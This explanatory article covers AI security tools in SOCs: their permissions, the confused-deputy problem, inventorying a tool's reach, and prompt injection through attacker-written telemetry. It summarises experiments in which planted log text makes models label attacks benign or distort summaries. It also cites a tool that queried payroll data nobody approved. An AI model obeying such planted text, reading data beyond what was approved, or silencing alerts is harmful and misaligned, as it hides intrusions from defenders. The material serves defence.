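# AI security tools with broad permissions: how intruders could use them, and how to limit and monitor them

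## What AI security tools do and why their access matters

An AI security tool is a program built on a large language model that reads security data and sorts alerts, advises analysts or acts against attacks. A large language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. When suitably connected to other programs, it can also send them requests. The main users of these tools are security operations centres (SOCs), the teams and systems that watch an organisation for attacks and respond to them.

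A tool that investigates a suspicious sign-in needs access to the sign-in records, and a tool that stops an attack needs permission to disable accounts or disconnect machines from the network. An intruder who misleads the tool or steals its credentials can use that access, and may be able to silence the alarms as well. Computer scientists described the general form of this problem in their work on the shared computers of the 1970s and 1980s, and most of their vocabulary still applies.

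### One alert, from log line to analyst

Suppose an accounts clerk opens an attached document, and it starts a program that no document should need. The clerk's laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which reports activity on each machine and can isolate the machine or run commands on it. The software logs the time, the machine, the signed-in user, the program that started, the program that launched it and the text of the command. Security staff call these records telemetry. The operating system supplies some of the fields, such as the time, but the person who caused the event can choose what appears in others, such as a file name or the text of a command.

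The log line goes to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from laptops, servers, mail systems and sign-in services and compares them with detection rules. A rule might match the laptop's line on its own, or only in combination with another event, such as the clerk's account signing in from an unfamiliar address ten minutes later. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, a short record with a severity rating and pointers to the log lines that triggered it.

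An analyst takes the alert from a queue and decides whether it deserves attention, a step called triage. If it does, she searches the SIEM for the account's other activity and reads the laptop's EDR records. If the attack is real, she responds, for example by isolating the laptop or disabling the account. In *The Augmented Analyst*, Hubbard (2026) divides the job into collecting, detecting, triaging, investigating and responding, and sees AI changing every stage.

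The pressure on security teams is easiest to see in triage. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. An AI tool in the alert queue can receive an alert about a clerk's laptop, run the searches an analyst would have run, and give her a written conclusion with the evidence attached. If it has the permissions, it can also isolate the laptop before she opens the case.

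### Tools that read, advise and act

What the tool does with the clerk's alert determines which permissions it needs, and therefore what an intruder stands to gain from it.

| Kind of tool | What it does with the alert | Permissions it needs | What an intruder gains by misleading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Gathers the related log lines and summarises them | Search logs, open case files | A false summary, or disclosure of data if the tool's output reaches the intruder |
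| Advises | Rates the alert and recommends a step | The same, usually with the right to write in tickets | A wrong decision by a person who trusts the recommendation |
| Acts | Isolates the laptop, disables the account or closes the alert | Rights to make changes in the EDR, SIEM or account system | The change itself |

Closing an alert belongs in the bottom row rather than under reading because it changes what people will look at, even though it doesn't touch a laptop or disable an account. An intruder may value closing an alert more than any other change.

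The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found in its tenth annual SOC survey, published in June 2026, that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools (Crowley, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 2026). This includes 36% who had made the tools a defined part of the SOC's work and 43% who used them outside any defined workflow. The question covered machine learning in general, which security products contained long before language models arrived, so 79% probably overstates the use of the tools described here.

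It is much less certain how much of that use is reading, advising or acting, because Crowley's figures combine all three. A tool that isolates machines on its own would ordinarily need a defined place in the workflow, so 36% seems a rough upper limit for the routine use of acting tools. The true share could be far lower. It could also exceed 36%, since a vendor's product might arrive with automatic response already switched on.

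Descriptions of individual deployments show that all three kinds exist in working SOCs, but don't give counts. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes a large financial firm whose tool read and advised by searching logs, summarising alerts, drafting tickets and suggesting next steps. It also describes analysts who type an order to quarantine a machine and let the tool carry it out, and teams that let a tool change detection rules directly.

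Many SOCs have AI security tools, but fewer have decided what the tools may do. The Hacker News (2026) reports that billions of dollars are going into AI-powered security platforms, including "agentic" tools, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also cites a survey of roughly 200 SOCs, run between January and March 2026, in which results lagged well behind adoption. Swimlane's *Why is AI Still Hard to Trust, Measure, and Govern?* (2026) reports similar findings from a separate SANS survey, in which 63% of organisations reported real shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats. Swimlane is a vendor, so its summary deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

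### The account behind the tool

A person signs in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. For a program that runs all night, an administrator instead creates a service identity, which is an account, key or token that the program uses to call other systems. The program makes these calls through application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. An EDR product's API, for example, might accept requests to list machines, fetch a file from one of them or isolate one. The administrator permits the service identity to make only some of these requests.

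When the AI tool needs the laptop's history, it sends the EDR system a request with its token. The EDR system matches the token to an account, checks that the account has permission for that kind of request, and answers. It does not check the reason for the request, and a request that an intruder provoked arrives in the same form and with the same token as one that serves an honest investigation.

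Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and calls it "the unit of accountability". For an AI tool, the principal is the service identity. If the tool isolates a laptop, the EDR system's log will therefore show that the tool's account did so. Unless somebody arranged for more detail, the log will not show whether an analyst asked for this, the model did it unprompted, or text from an intruder led the model to do it.

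These accounts tend to start with broad permissions. Patel writes that early trials often give the tool read access to all logs and cases, sometimes with limited rights to make changes "just for testing", and that six months later the trial account is still live and daily operations depend on it. At the financial firm he describes, an audit found that the tool had queried personnel and payroll data during an investigation of a fraudulent email. No one had approved that use, and no intruder was involved. The tool had been given a vague request to gather context about an employee, and its account had permission to read payroll data.

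Product defaults may add to the problem. In Crowley's survey, 38% of respondents used vendors' AI products without customising them, and a team that does this is likely to accept the permissions the vendor requests. In the same report, Maxim Deweerdt, a SANS instructor who works on incident response, writes that most teams he works with have engineered their coverage of endpoints but only assumed their coverage of identities. That assumption is risky when a service identity has rights across the whole organisation.

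### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, is the standard account of how an outsider can use a program's access. In it, Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. It was stored in a directory named SYSX. The company's engineers had modified it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called a home files licence, which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records.

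The compiler also had an older, separate feature that let customers name a file to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every component had worked as designed, and Hardy shows that the obvious fixes are awkward. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until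 the engineers added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, but could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. This confusion gave rise to the term "confused deputy", which means a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its own authority. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify which authority it was using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities.

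### Ambient authority and least privilege

The licence is an example of what programmers now call ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to whatever a program is asked to do. The program names an object and an operation, and the request succeeds if the program's account has the right, whatever prompted it. *Security Like It's 1977*, an essay by the security vendor Semgrep, credits Mark Miller and Dean Tribble with coining the term and says the compiler's permissions depended on "who it was, not what it was asked to do". The permissions of a service identity with a standing token work the same way.

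Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file has none to hand over, so the attack cannot start. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "No Designation Without Authority", meaning that nobody can point a program at a resource without also supplying the right to use it. They argue that systems that instead keep a list of permitted accounts beside each resource cannot have this property, because names are supplied separately from permissions.

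Miller and colleagues also observe that systems built on such lists assign rights to accounts, because administrators can keep track of a stable set of accounts but not of every running copy of every program. They note that creating a separate account for one program is still not the same as setting rights for each running instance. When an AI tool has its own service identity, that account separates the tool from other software, but it does not separate the tool's work on the clerk's laptop from its work on the finance director's. If the tool picks up an instruction during either task, it can use every right the account holds to carry it out.

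Least privilege, the older and simpler discipline, is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published nearly the same rule a year earlier. They recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it reduces the interactions among privileged programs, so fewer programs need an audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They compare it to the military rule of need-to-know.

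Least privilege would not have cured the compiler's confusion, but it would have made the confusion cheap. A licence to write one statistics file, in place of every file in SYSX, would have left the billing records out of reach. (The statistics file itself would still have needed protection, as Hardy points out to readers who hope to do without capabilities.)

### Why a misled AI tool is a confused deputy

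Suppose an intruder now controls the clerk's laptop. The clerk's account can read the clerk's mail and a few shared folders, while the AI tool's account can search every log in the organisation and disable any user. The intruder has no password for the tool and no permission to call it, but can make the laptop record text of their choosing, which the tool will read when it investigates. Telemetry injection means causing a system to record attacker-written text that an AI tool will later read. It is one way to deliver an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a language model reads while doing its task.

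If the model follows the hidden instruction and requests that an administrator's account be disabled, the request goes out under the tool's service identity. The account system checks the token, confirms that the tool is allowed to disable the account, and disables it. The intruder has escalated their privileges by using rights the tool already had, so an auditor who compared everyone's permissions before and after would find no difference.

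Language models are unusually easy to confuse because they don't process instructions and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects data, such as a name, and a badly written application runs them. Programmers can prevent this reliably because a database can receive commands and data separately and will then never execute the data. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the contents of the log line as a single run of text, and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the log line as data and train the model to give it less weight, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not create a boundary between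 data and instructions.

David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. This argument applies to the present design of these models, and a different design might avoid the problem. Either way, someone deploying a tool in 2026 should assume that an attacker can coerce it, and judge the potential harm by what the attacker could do by calling its connected systems directly.

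The comparison with the compiler is imperfect in one respect. Tymshare's customer was an authorised user who filled in a field meant for customers, and a capability would have kept the customer's authority attached to that field. A language model merges text from different sources, so nothing inside it keeps each source's authority attached to its text. The ordinary software around the model has to track that authority, and it can refuse a request however persuasive the text behind it was.

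### Two routes to the tool's access

An intruder can use the tool's permissions by influencing its decisions or by taking over its credentials or software. A defence against one may offer no protection against the other, so the distinction matters throughout the design of a deployment.

Influencing the judgement means giving the model input that changes its output. The best-known method is hidden instructions, which Patel says can be placed in log entries, email bodies and ticket notes. False evidence can also mislead the tool without giving it any instructions. For example, an intruder could make a theft of files look like a scheduled backup, which might mislead a human analyst too. The intruder's control is indirect and uncertain, because the model may ignore the text and can make only the requests that the tool's software allows.

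An intruder who takes over the tool's credentials or software does not need to mislead the model. Someone who copies the tool's token can send requests straight to the EDR system, and someone who controls the tool's server or alters its code can do the same from inside. The intruder can also use permissions that the tool never exercises, such as a right left over from a trial, and can skip any check that exists only in the tool's own software. For example, developers may limit the model to a closed action list, a fixed set of response actions that it can choose from but not add to. If only the tool's code enforces the list, it restrains a misled model but not an intruder with a stolen token. The same limit restrains both if the EDR system enforces it on the account.

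An intruder can also combine these routes. A misled tool with permission to read stored secrets might disclose a credential, which the intruder could then use without having to mislead the model again. In either case, the tool's reach sets the outer limit of the harm. Its reach is the set of systems, data and accounts that its service identity can read or change, directly or through further steps.

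### Why the detection role makes matters worse

Tymshare's compiler played no role in protecting the billing file, so whoever next needed the records could discover the loss without its help. Misuse of an AI security tool is harder to notice because the SOC relies on the tool itself to detect this kind of misuse.

Suppose the intruder moves from the clerk's laptop to a server, and the EDR software there raises an alert. If the AI tool handles triage, the alert goes to the tool first. An intruder who can make the model disable an account may also be able to make it rate the alert as harmless, and then no analyst opens it. In Crowley's survey, the most common triggers for a SOC's response were endpoint security alerts, named by 86% of respondents, and automated SIEM alerts, named by 78%. A triage tool handles both. One wrongly closed alert would not stand out in the kind of organisation that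 Fuchs describes, where nearly half of the queue goes unexamined.

An intruder can also hide within the tool's normal work. A detection rule ought to catch a clerk's account searching the mail logs of forty colleagues at three in the morning, but the AI tool may run such searches every night. Its owners also expect it to isolate machines, read case files and look up administrators' accounts, so an intruder who does these things through the tool fits a pattern that other monitoring already accepts. Where the tool is allowed to edit detection rules, as in some of the teams that Patel describes, the intruder could suppress a whole class of future alerts with one small change.

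People are a weaker check on AI security tools than they appear. Crowley says the biggest AI risk in a SOC is "an analyst who trusts" a bad tool, and warns of confident, well-formatted output that nobody present has the expertise to challenge. An analyst who reads only the tool's summary of the clerk's alert sees only the evidence the model selected. There is also reason to distrust any log that the tool itself can change, since Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering that a system stores internally.

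A SOC still has other ways to learn of an intrusion. In the same survey, 77% of respondents counted user reports among their triggers, and 63% counted evidence from threat hunting, in which analysts look for intruders without waiting for an alert. How much a misled tool can hide depends largely on how many of these other channels are independent of it, and a SOC that sends user reports through the same triage tool loses one of them. Leaving the tool out is also a risk, because an alert that nobody has time to read helps an intruder as much as one that a misled tool has closed.

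## Listing everything the tool can read and change

Administrators grant an AI security tool permissions in several systems, often months apart, so no single screen shows everything it can read and change. To compile a full list, an administrator finds every identity the tool uses, lists what each one is allowed to do, compares that with what it has done, and checks whether any permission can be used to gain further access.

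Tarnbrook, an invented food distributor, has 2,000 laptops and 300 servers. Its security systems raise 1,000 alerts a day. An AI security tool closes 900 of them and leaves 100 for the analysts. The tool works under one service identity with ten permissions. It can read alerts, logs, the staff directory and mail. It can also close alerts, edit detection rules, isolate machines, run scripts, disable accounts and reset credentials. Nobody restricted these permissions to particular machines or accounts, so they also apply to administrators' accounts and to the servers that run the security systems.

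### Finding the identities and keys

The search starts in the identity provider, the system that holds an organisation's accounts and checks their sign-ins (Microsoft's is Entra ID). The administrator looks there for registered applications and dedicated agent identities, and also for ordinary user accounts, because some agents run under an account that looks like a person's. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, a guide to the company's AI security product, says that the customer assigns an existing user account to any agent that a partner company built, so a search for applications alone would miss those agents.

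EDR products, SIEMs and ticket systems may also issue their own API keys, which don't appear in the identity provider. Comparing the inventory with the tool's settings can reveal missing credentials, because the settings show which systems the tool connects to and every connection needs a credential. For example, if the tool can isolate laptops but no identity in the inventory has that right, the inventory is incomplete.

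Delegated grants also belong in the inventory. These are recorded consents that let a program act on behalf of a signed-in user, and they are easy to overlook because they add no new accounts.

For each key, the inventory should give its age, its expiry date, where copies are and who can issue another. Old keys are common. For *State of Cloud Security* (2026), Datadog, a monitoring vendor, analysed data from thousands of its customers. Among identities with an active long-lived key, about 30% on Amazon's cloud, 29% on Google's and 13% in Entra ID had one more than three years old. A key from a forgotten trial, like those Patel describes, may therefore still work.

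Compass Security, which tested Entra's newer agent identities in 2026, found that their credentials are attached to a "blueprint", a template that can have several agent identities under it. An owner of the blueprint, or someone with certain administrator roles, can add a credential and then act as any of those agents. An inventory that lists an agent but omits its blueprint and the blueprint's owners therefore leaves out people who could take over the agent.

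### Borrowed rights and standing rights

A tool can have delegated access, which means it acts with the rights of the analyst using it, or standing access, which means it acts under a service identity whose rights apply at all hours. The inventory has to record which applies, because the permission's name may not show it. Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device* lists the same name, Machine.LiveResponse, for both the delegated and standing forms of the permission that lets a program run scripts on a machine through Microsoft's EDR product.

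Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* describes the delegated model in Cortex XSIAM, the company's SOC platform. An agent can use only the actions assigned to it, and only within the permissions of the user who called it. The platform records which agent ran each action and which user invoked it, so an investigator can trace a laptop's isolation back to a person. CrowdStrike makes a similar claim for its assistant, Charlotte AI, in its marketing material.

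The drawback is that the tool's access depends on who is using it. If Tarnbrook's most senior administrator asked a delegated tool to summarise a suspicious email containing hidden instructions, the tool would read them with that administrator's rights. A purely delegated tool also needs somebody to start it. Tarnbrook's tool closes 900 alerts a day, or one every 96 seconds, and no analyst could start that many investigations by hand.

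A standing identity can run overnight, and its rights can be much narrower than any analyst's. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent needs only three permissions to handle cloud and identity alerts, and none of them lets it isolate a machine, no matter who asks. The disadvantage, as with the standing tokens described earlier, is that every right is available during every task.

Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for the triage agent, but customers can instead connect an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions. Microsoft advises giving such an account a distant expiry date so that the agent doesn't stop working. It also warns that the account can't use Privileged Identity Management, which grants administrator rights for limited periods. The agent therefore holds a user's full permissions at all times, without a person operating the account.

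ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says that an agent on that workflow platform runs either as the user who invoked it or as its own "AI user." A setting called role masking limits the agent's roles only when it runs as the invoking user, so switching the agent to an AI user can remove this safeguard without anyone noticing.

### Reading what each identity may do

The list of permissions should come from the systems that enforce them, since a setup guide shows only what a vendor asked for. For example, Google Cloud's *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint*, a guide to connecting Google's SOC platform to Microsoft's EDR product, instructs customers to give a standing identity 14 permissions on the EDR product and create a secret for it. Machine.LiveResponse isn't among the 14, but the integration offers an action that runs live response commands, and Microsoft requires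 that permission for them. A customer who uses the action must therefore have granted a permission that isn't on the guide's list.

The number of permissions varies widely with the job. Microsoft's triage agent needs five to handle reported phishing emails, including one to read the content of mail. Zscaler's *Permission Requirements for Microsoft* lists 24 on the EDR product alone, for a service in which an outside company investigates and responds to a customer's alerts. But the count is a poor measure of risk, because one permission to run scripts can be riskier than twenty to read records. It helps to write down in ordinary words what each permission allows. The names in the table come from the Microsoft, Google Cloud and Zscaler lists, and the detail about Machine.Isolate comes from D3 Security's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, which matches the actions in a security automation product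 to the permissions they need.

| Permission | What it allows | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (manage) | Classify and resolve alerts | Resolving a real attack as a false alarm takes no further right |
| AdvancedQuery.Read.All | Run searches across EDR records | Results can include the full text of commands |
| Machine.Isolate | Disconnect a machine from the network | The same permission reconnects it |
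| Machine.LiveResponse | Run scripts on a machine | It also fetches files |
| Machine.Offboard | Remove a machine from the EDR service | The machine stops reporting |
| Ti.ReadWrite.All | Manage the indicators used to detect or block threats | This includes indicators that other people created |
| SecurityIdentitiesActions.ReadWrite.All | Disable user accounts | It also enables them again |
| Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy | Create applications and manage their secrets | Each new application is another identity to list |

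An identity can also get permissions indirectly. Compass Security found that an Entra agent can inherit permissions from its blueprint, and that these don't appear when an administrator looks up the agent itself. Broad directory roles cause a similar problem. *Abuse and Detection of M365D Live Response for privilege escalation*, a practitioner's post, says that Global and Security Administrators keep their access to Microsoft's security portal even after an organisation adopts its finer-grained permission model. Zscaler asks for the Security Administrator role when customers want it to take remedial action as well as investigate.

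Default settings need checking along with permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, automatic investigation is on by default once a customer has opted in. It covers every alert from a long list of supported log sources, including products from Amazon, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Okta, and begins five minutes after the alert. However, an administrator has to turn on the audit log of the agent's investigations. In Cortex XSIAM, actions marked as sensitive always require a user's approval, so the protection depends on which actions are marked. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role-based access control*, the platform's top two administrator roles have full rights to view and edit agents and actions by default. The inventory should list those administrators as people who can change what the tool does.

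The list goes out of date. Microsoft has told customers that it will move them to a unified permission system in its security portal between late September and late December 2026 and import their old roles automatically. Under the new system, an administrator can assign a role so that it includes permissions Microsoft adds later, so an identity with that role could gain access without anyone at the customer making a change.

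### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

Once the list exists, the administrator marks each permission the identity has used over a set period, commonly 90 days. This requires a log of the identity's calls and a way to match each call to a permission. For Google's SOC platform, Google Cloud's *Permissions for the Chronicle API* lists the permission each type of request needs and the record it leaves in the audit log. If logging was off, the period starts when someone turns it on.

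At Tarnbrook, 90 days of logs would show about 81,000 closed alerts and perhaps no credential resets. The tool may still need permission to reset credentials in an emergency, but if it hasn't used that permission in 90 days, somebody should be able to say what it is for. Regular use doesn't prove that the tool needs a permission, either. In the audit that Patel describes, the tool's access to payroll records would have counted as used, though nobody had approved it.

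Available measurements suggest that most organisations will find a wide gap. These measurements all come from companies that sell security or access-management products, and none deals specifically with AI security tools.

The largest recent study is Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Oso sells software for managing permissions and worked with Cyera, a data security vendor. The study covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and found that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it once, so opening a single document counts as full use of the right to read documents. Much of the unused 96% seems to come from people who never act in an application, since only 4 workers in 100 took any action in most applications. Workers who did act used 17% of their permissions, which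 is a better guide to an account in daily use. The study covers human accounts, so its figures apply most directly to a tool that uses a person's account.

Earlier vendor studies of cloud systems also found that many permissions go unused. Microsoft (2021) used data from risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and reported that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. A later edition, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, found that 1% of granted permissions were in use and that more than 80% of the identities belonging to programs and machines were inactive. Sonrai Security, another vendor, studied 25 large enterprises in 2024 and, according to SC Media's *Lax cloud resource monitoring exposes sensitive data*, found that 92% of identities with sensitive permissions had been inactive for over 90 days.

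None of these samples is random. Organisations that agree to a risk assessment may suspect a problem, while Oso says its sample consists of companies that already take security seriously. These biases could skew the results in opposite directions, yet the results agree. The finding that there is a large gap therefore seems well supported, although the exact percentages don't apply to any particular tool.

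Evidence that the gap leads to harm is weaker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud-related breach named excessive permissions as a cause. That figure is based on what respondents believed, and nobody compared their organisations with similar ones that had tighter permissions.

### Following the indirect steps

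A list of direct permissions understates what the tool can read and change, because some permissions can be used to gain others. The administrator checks whether each permission on the list could be used to get a credential, a role or control of a machine that the tool's identity doesn't already have. The administrator adds anything that could be gained this way to the list, then checks the additions in the same way until there is nothing new to add.

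The ability to run scripts usually adds the most to this list. EDR software generally runs with the highest rights on the machine, and so do the scripts it starts. A script can therefore read any file there, including saved credentials, and use the machine's connections to other systems. If the machine is a server that manages the company's accounts, anyone who can run scripts on it through the EDR software effectively controls those accounts.

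What an identity can do by running scripts depends partly on who writes them. Microsoft's live response accepts only scripts from the customer's library, and adding to the library takes a separate permission, Library.Manage. Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Scripts Library permissions* also distinguishes between editing scripts and running them. An identity with both rights can run anything, while one that can only run scripts is limited to what the existing ones allow, though a general-purpose script in the library may allow a great deal. Akto, a vendor of security for AI agents, asks its customers for both rights. At Tarnbrook, the tool itself supplies the script.

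A tool that can reset a credential can sign in to that person's account and use all its rights, unless a second sign-in check stops it. If the permission covers administrators, the tool can do everything those administrators can do. For example, none of the ten permissions held by Tarnbrook's tool lets it grant roles, but it could reset the password of an administrator who can grant them and sign in as that person.

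The right to grant roles directly is just as broad, since an identity with that right can grant itself whatever access it lacks. Some permissions confer this right even though their names don't suggest it. NHI Mgmt Group's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* cites a 2024 Datadog finding about a role for managing Azure key vaults, Microsoft's stores for secrets. An identity with the role could add itself to a vault's access policy and then read every secret inside.

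Product restrictions prevent only some of these cases. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to Entra agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and accepted 944, including six that the firm classes as dangerous. One of those six lets its holder assign administrator roles.

Someone who can edit rules can silence future alerts and also limit which alerts reach the AI tool. Microsoft's triage agent doesn't examine alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved, so whoever writes tuning rules can keep alerts away from it. At Tarnbrook, a weakened rule could stop the SIEM from raising an alert at all. That alert wouldn't be among the day's 1,000, so a later review of the 900 closed alerts wouldn't find it.

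### When reading is enough

Read access to security data can let someone do more than read, because logs and mail can contain working credentials, and anyone who finds one can do whatever it permits. A program may write its access token into an error message, or an engineer may type a password as part of a command, which the EDR software then records. Mail can contain password-reset links and credentials that colleagues sent one another. Administrators often treat read access as the safe part of the list, and Oso ranks it a lower priority than the rights to modify, delete and export. That ranking is sensible for ordinary business records but fits security data less well.

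The same issue arises when a tool searches machines for secrets. According to SailPoint's *CrowdStrike Permissions Reference*, a SailPoint identity security product does this through the remote-command feature of CrowdStrike's EDR software. The search is protective and sounds like read-only access, but the permission behind it lets the product execute commands on devices.

Read access is also hard to judge from a permission's name, because permission to search logs covers whatever other teams decide to log. If Tarnbrook connected its payroll application to the SIEM, the AI tool could read payroll events without any change to its permissions. The inventory therefore has to list the log sources each read permission covers, and someone has to update it whenever a team adds a source.

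### The reach of Tarnbrook's tool

Applying these steps to Tarnbrook's ten permissions gives the following result.

| Permission | Direct reach | Reach through further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | All 1,000 alerts a day | Knowledge of what the SOC has noticed |
| Read logs | Records from 2,300 machines and connected services | Any system whose credentials appear in a log |
| Read directory | Every account, group and role | Knowledge of which accounts have the widest rights |
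| Read mail | Every mailbox | Any account whose credentials or reset links appear in mail |
| Close alerts | Any of the 1,000 alerts, though the tool normally closes 900 | Control over which alerts the analysts see |
| Edit rules | Every detection rule | Control over which events become alerts |
| Isolate machines | 2,300 machines | Interruption of any service that runs on them |
| Run scripts | Code on 2,300 machines | All data and saved credentials on them, and the systems those credentials open |
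| Disable accounts | Every account, including analysts' and administrators' | Loss of the people who would respond |
| Reset credentials | Every account | Everything any account can do, including granting roles |

The tool couldn't run code on all 2,300 machines (2,000 laptops and 300 servers) at once. If Tarnbrook used Microsoft's EDR product, which allows ten live response calls a minute, reaching them all would take at least 230 minutes, or just under four hours. A further limit of 50 simultaneous sessions would double that time if every script ran for the maximum ten minutes. A request to a machine that is switched off waits in a queue for up to two hours, so the tool would miss some laptops on any given day. These limits give defenders some time to notice, but they don't reduce the number of machines the tool has permission to run code on.

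The permission to run scripts and the permission to reset credentials each allow nearly every other action in the table. An intruder could read the logs, change the rules or disable an account by running a script on the right server, or by resetting an administrator's credentials and logging in with them. If Tarnbrook withdrew the tool's permission to isolate machines but let it keep running scripts, the tool could still cut any machine off from the network. Reducing the tool's permissions therefore has to start with those that can substitute for others.

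## Testing whether outsiders can influence the tool through its data

The tool closes 900 alerts a day at Tarnbrook. One of them could be a real attack that the intruder disguised by writing a false explanation into the log. The SOC can test for this with harmless text before the tool goes live, and published experiments show which kinds to include.

### The parts of a log that attackers write

When someone requests a page from Tarnbrook's website, the server records the time and the address the connection came from. The visitor's software supplies the rest, including the page address, the browser name and anything typed into a form, so a visitor can put any text in those fields. Other log sources have similar fields.

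| Log source | Text an outsider can choose | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Page address, browser name, form contents | Anyone who can open the site |
| Sign-in service | The username in a failed sign-in | Anyone who can reach the sign-in page |
| Mail | Display name, subject, body, attachment names | Anyone who can send an email |
| Name lookups | The domain name a machine looked up | Anyone whose link or program the machine opens |
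| EDR on laptops | File names, text of commands | Anyone who runs a program on the laptop |

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) explains that an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or document has to hope that somebody opens it, whereas a security operations center (SOC) collects attack traffic on purpose. A request that probes a website for a weakness can also carry text meant for the model.

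The SOC can't delete such text from its logs, because an investigator needs to know exactly what the attacker sent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a proposal for investigating intrusions with fake cloud resources, therefore treats logs as untrusted input whenever a language model reads them. Decoys increase the exposure because they are meant for intruders to access, and intruders can write anything to a decoy that accepts files.

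Error messages need particular attention because they often include the input that caused the error. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) sent faulty requests to three test applications and counted how often text from those requests appeared in the telemetry. It appeared about 75 times per 100 requests on a social network, 22 on a hotel booking system and 5.5 on an online shop. Because the results vary so much between applications, a SOC has to measure its own systems.

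Older defences against log tampering clean up line breaks and control characters so that nobody can forge an entry. They don't stop an ordinary sentence in a username field, which leaves the log's format intact but can still mislead a model.

### False authority and forged structure

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text influences a model that reads logs for a security operations centre. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to run database commands through a web form. In each malicious log, they added text to one field that an outsider could control. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response.

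The tests used four kinds of text. Some entries contained a plain order to disregard earlier instructions, and others contained instructions disguised as encoded data. A third group falsely claimed authority, for example in a note that seemed to come from the security team. The rest imitated the labels that software puts around a log, so that the model would treat the attacker's words as the system's own verdict.

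The tests covered four levels of defence. The first had no defences. The second used structured prompts, which put each field inside labels and included a statement that the contents were data. The third used structured prompts and a keyword scrubber that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used structured prompts without the scrubber, but limited the model's answer to a fixed set of labels or sentences. Four levels of defence, four kinds of text and three tasks make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs.

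| Defence | Malicious logs labelled benign after a false claim of authority | Summaries corrupted by forged structure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Structured prompts | 15% | 75% |
| Structured prompts and scrubber | 22% | 27% |
| Structured prompts and output limits | 33% | 38% |

Plain orders never made the model label a malicious log as benign. Text disguised as encoded data failed to do so in all 12 conditions where it was tested. This suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks unaided and that the planted text caused the errors in the table.

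Structured prompts cut the success of false authority from 68% to 15%, and neither of the other defences improved on that. With 120 logs in each condition, the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the rise to 33% probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang point out that an output limit takes effect after the model has read the false claim, so it restricts how the model can express a wrong conclusion but doesn't stop the model from reaching one.

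Across all conditions, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with output limits. Two kinds of text that almost never worked make up half of the cases in that average, so it understates how often a competent attacker could expect to succeed.

When forged structure corrupted a summary, the model left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never called the attack benign outright, so a test that only looked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

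The experiment tested one small model on artificial logs. The model had no tools, so it couldn't search for more evidence or change anything. The results are therefore direct evidence about AI security tools that read and advise, but not about those that act.

### Plausible wrong diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues tested IT operations agents, which read telemetry to find out why software has failed and then propose or carry out a repair. The researchers provoked errors and planted text in the telemetry that gave a believable but false cause. The text also suggested a repair that would weaken the system, such as returning to a software version with a known flaw.

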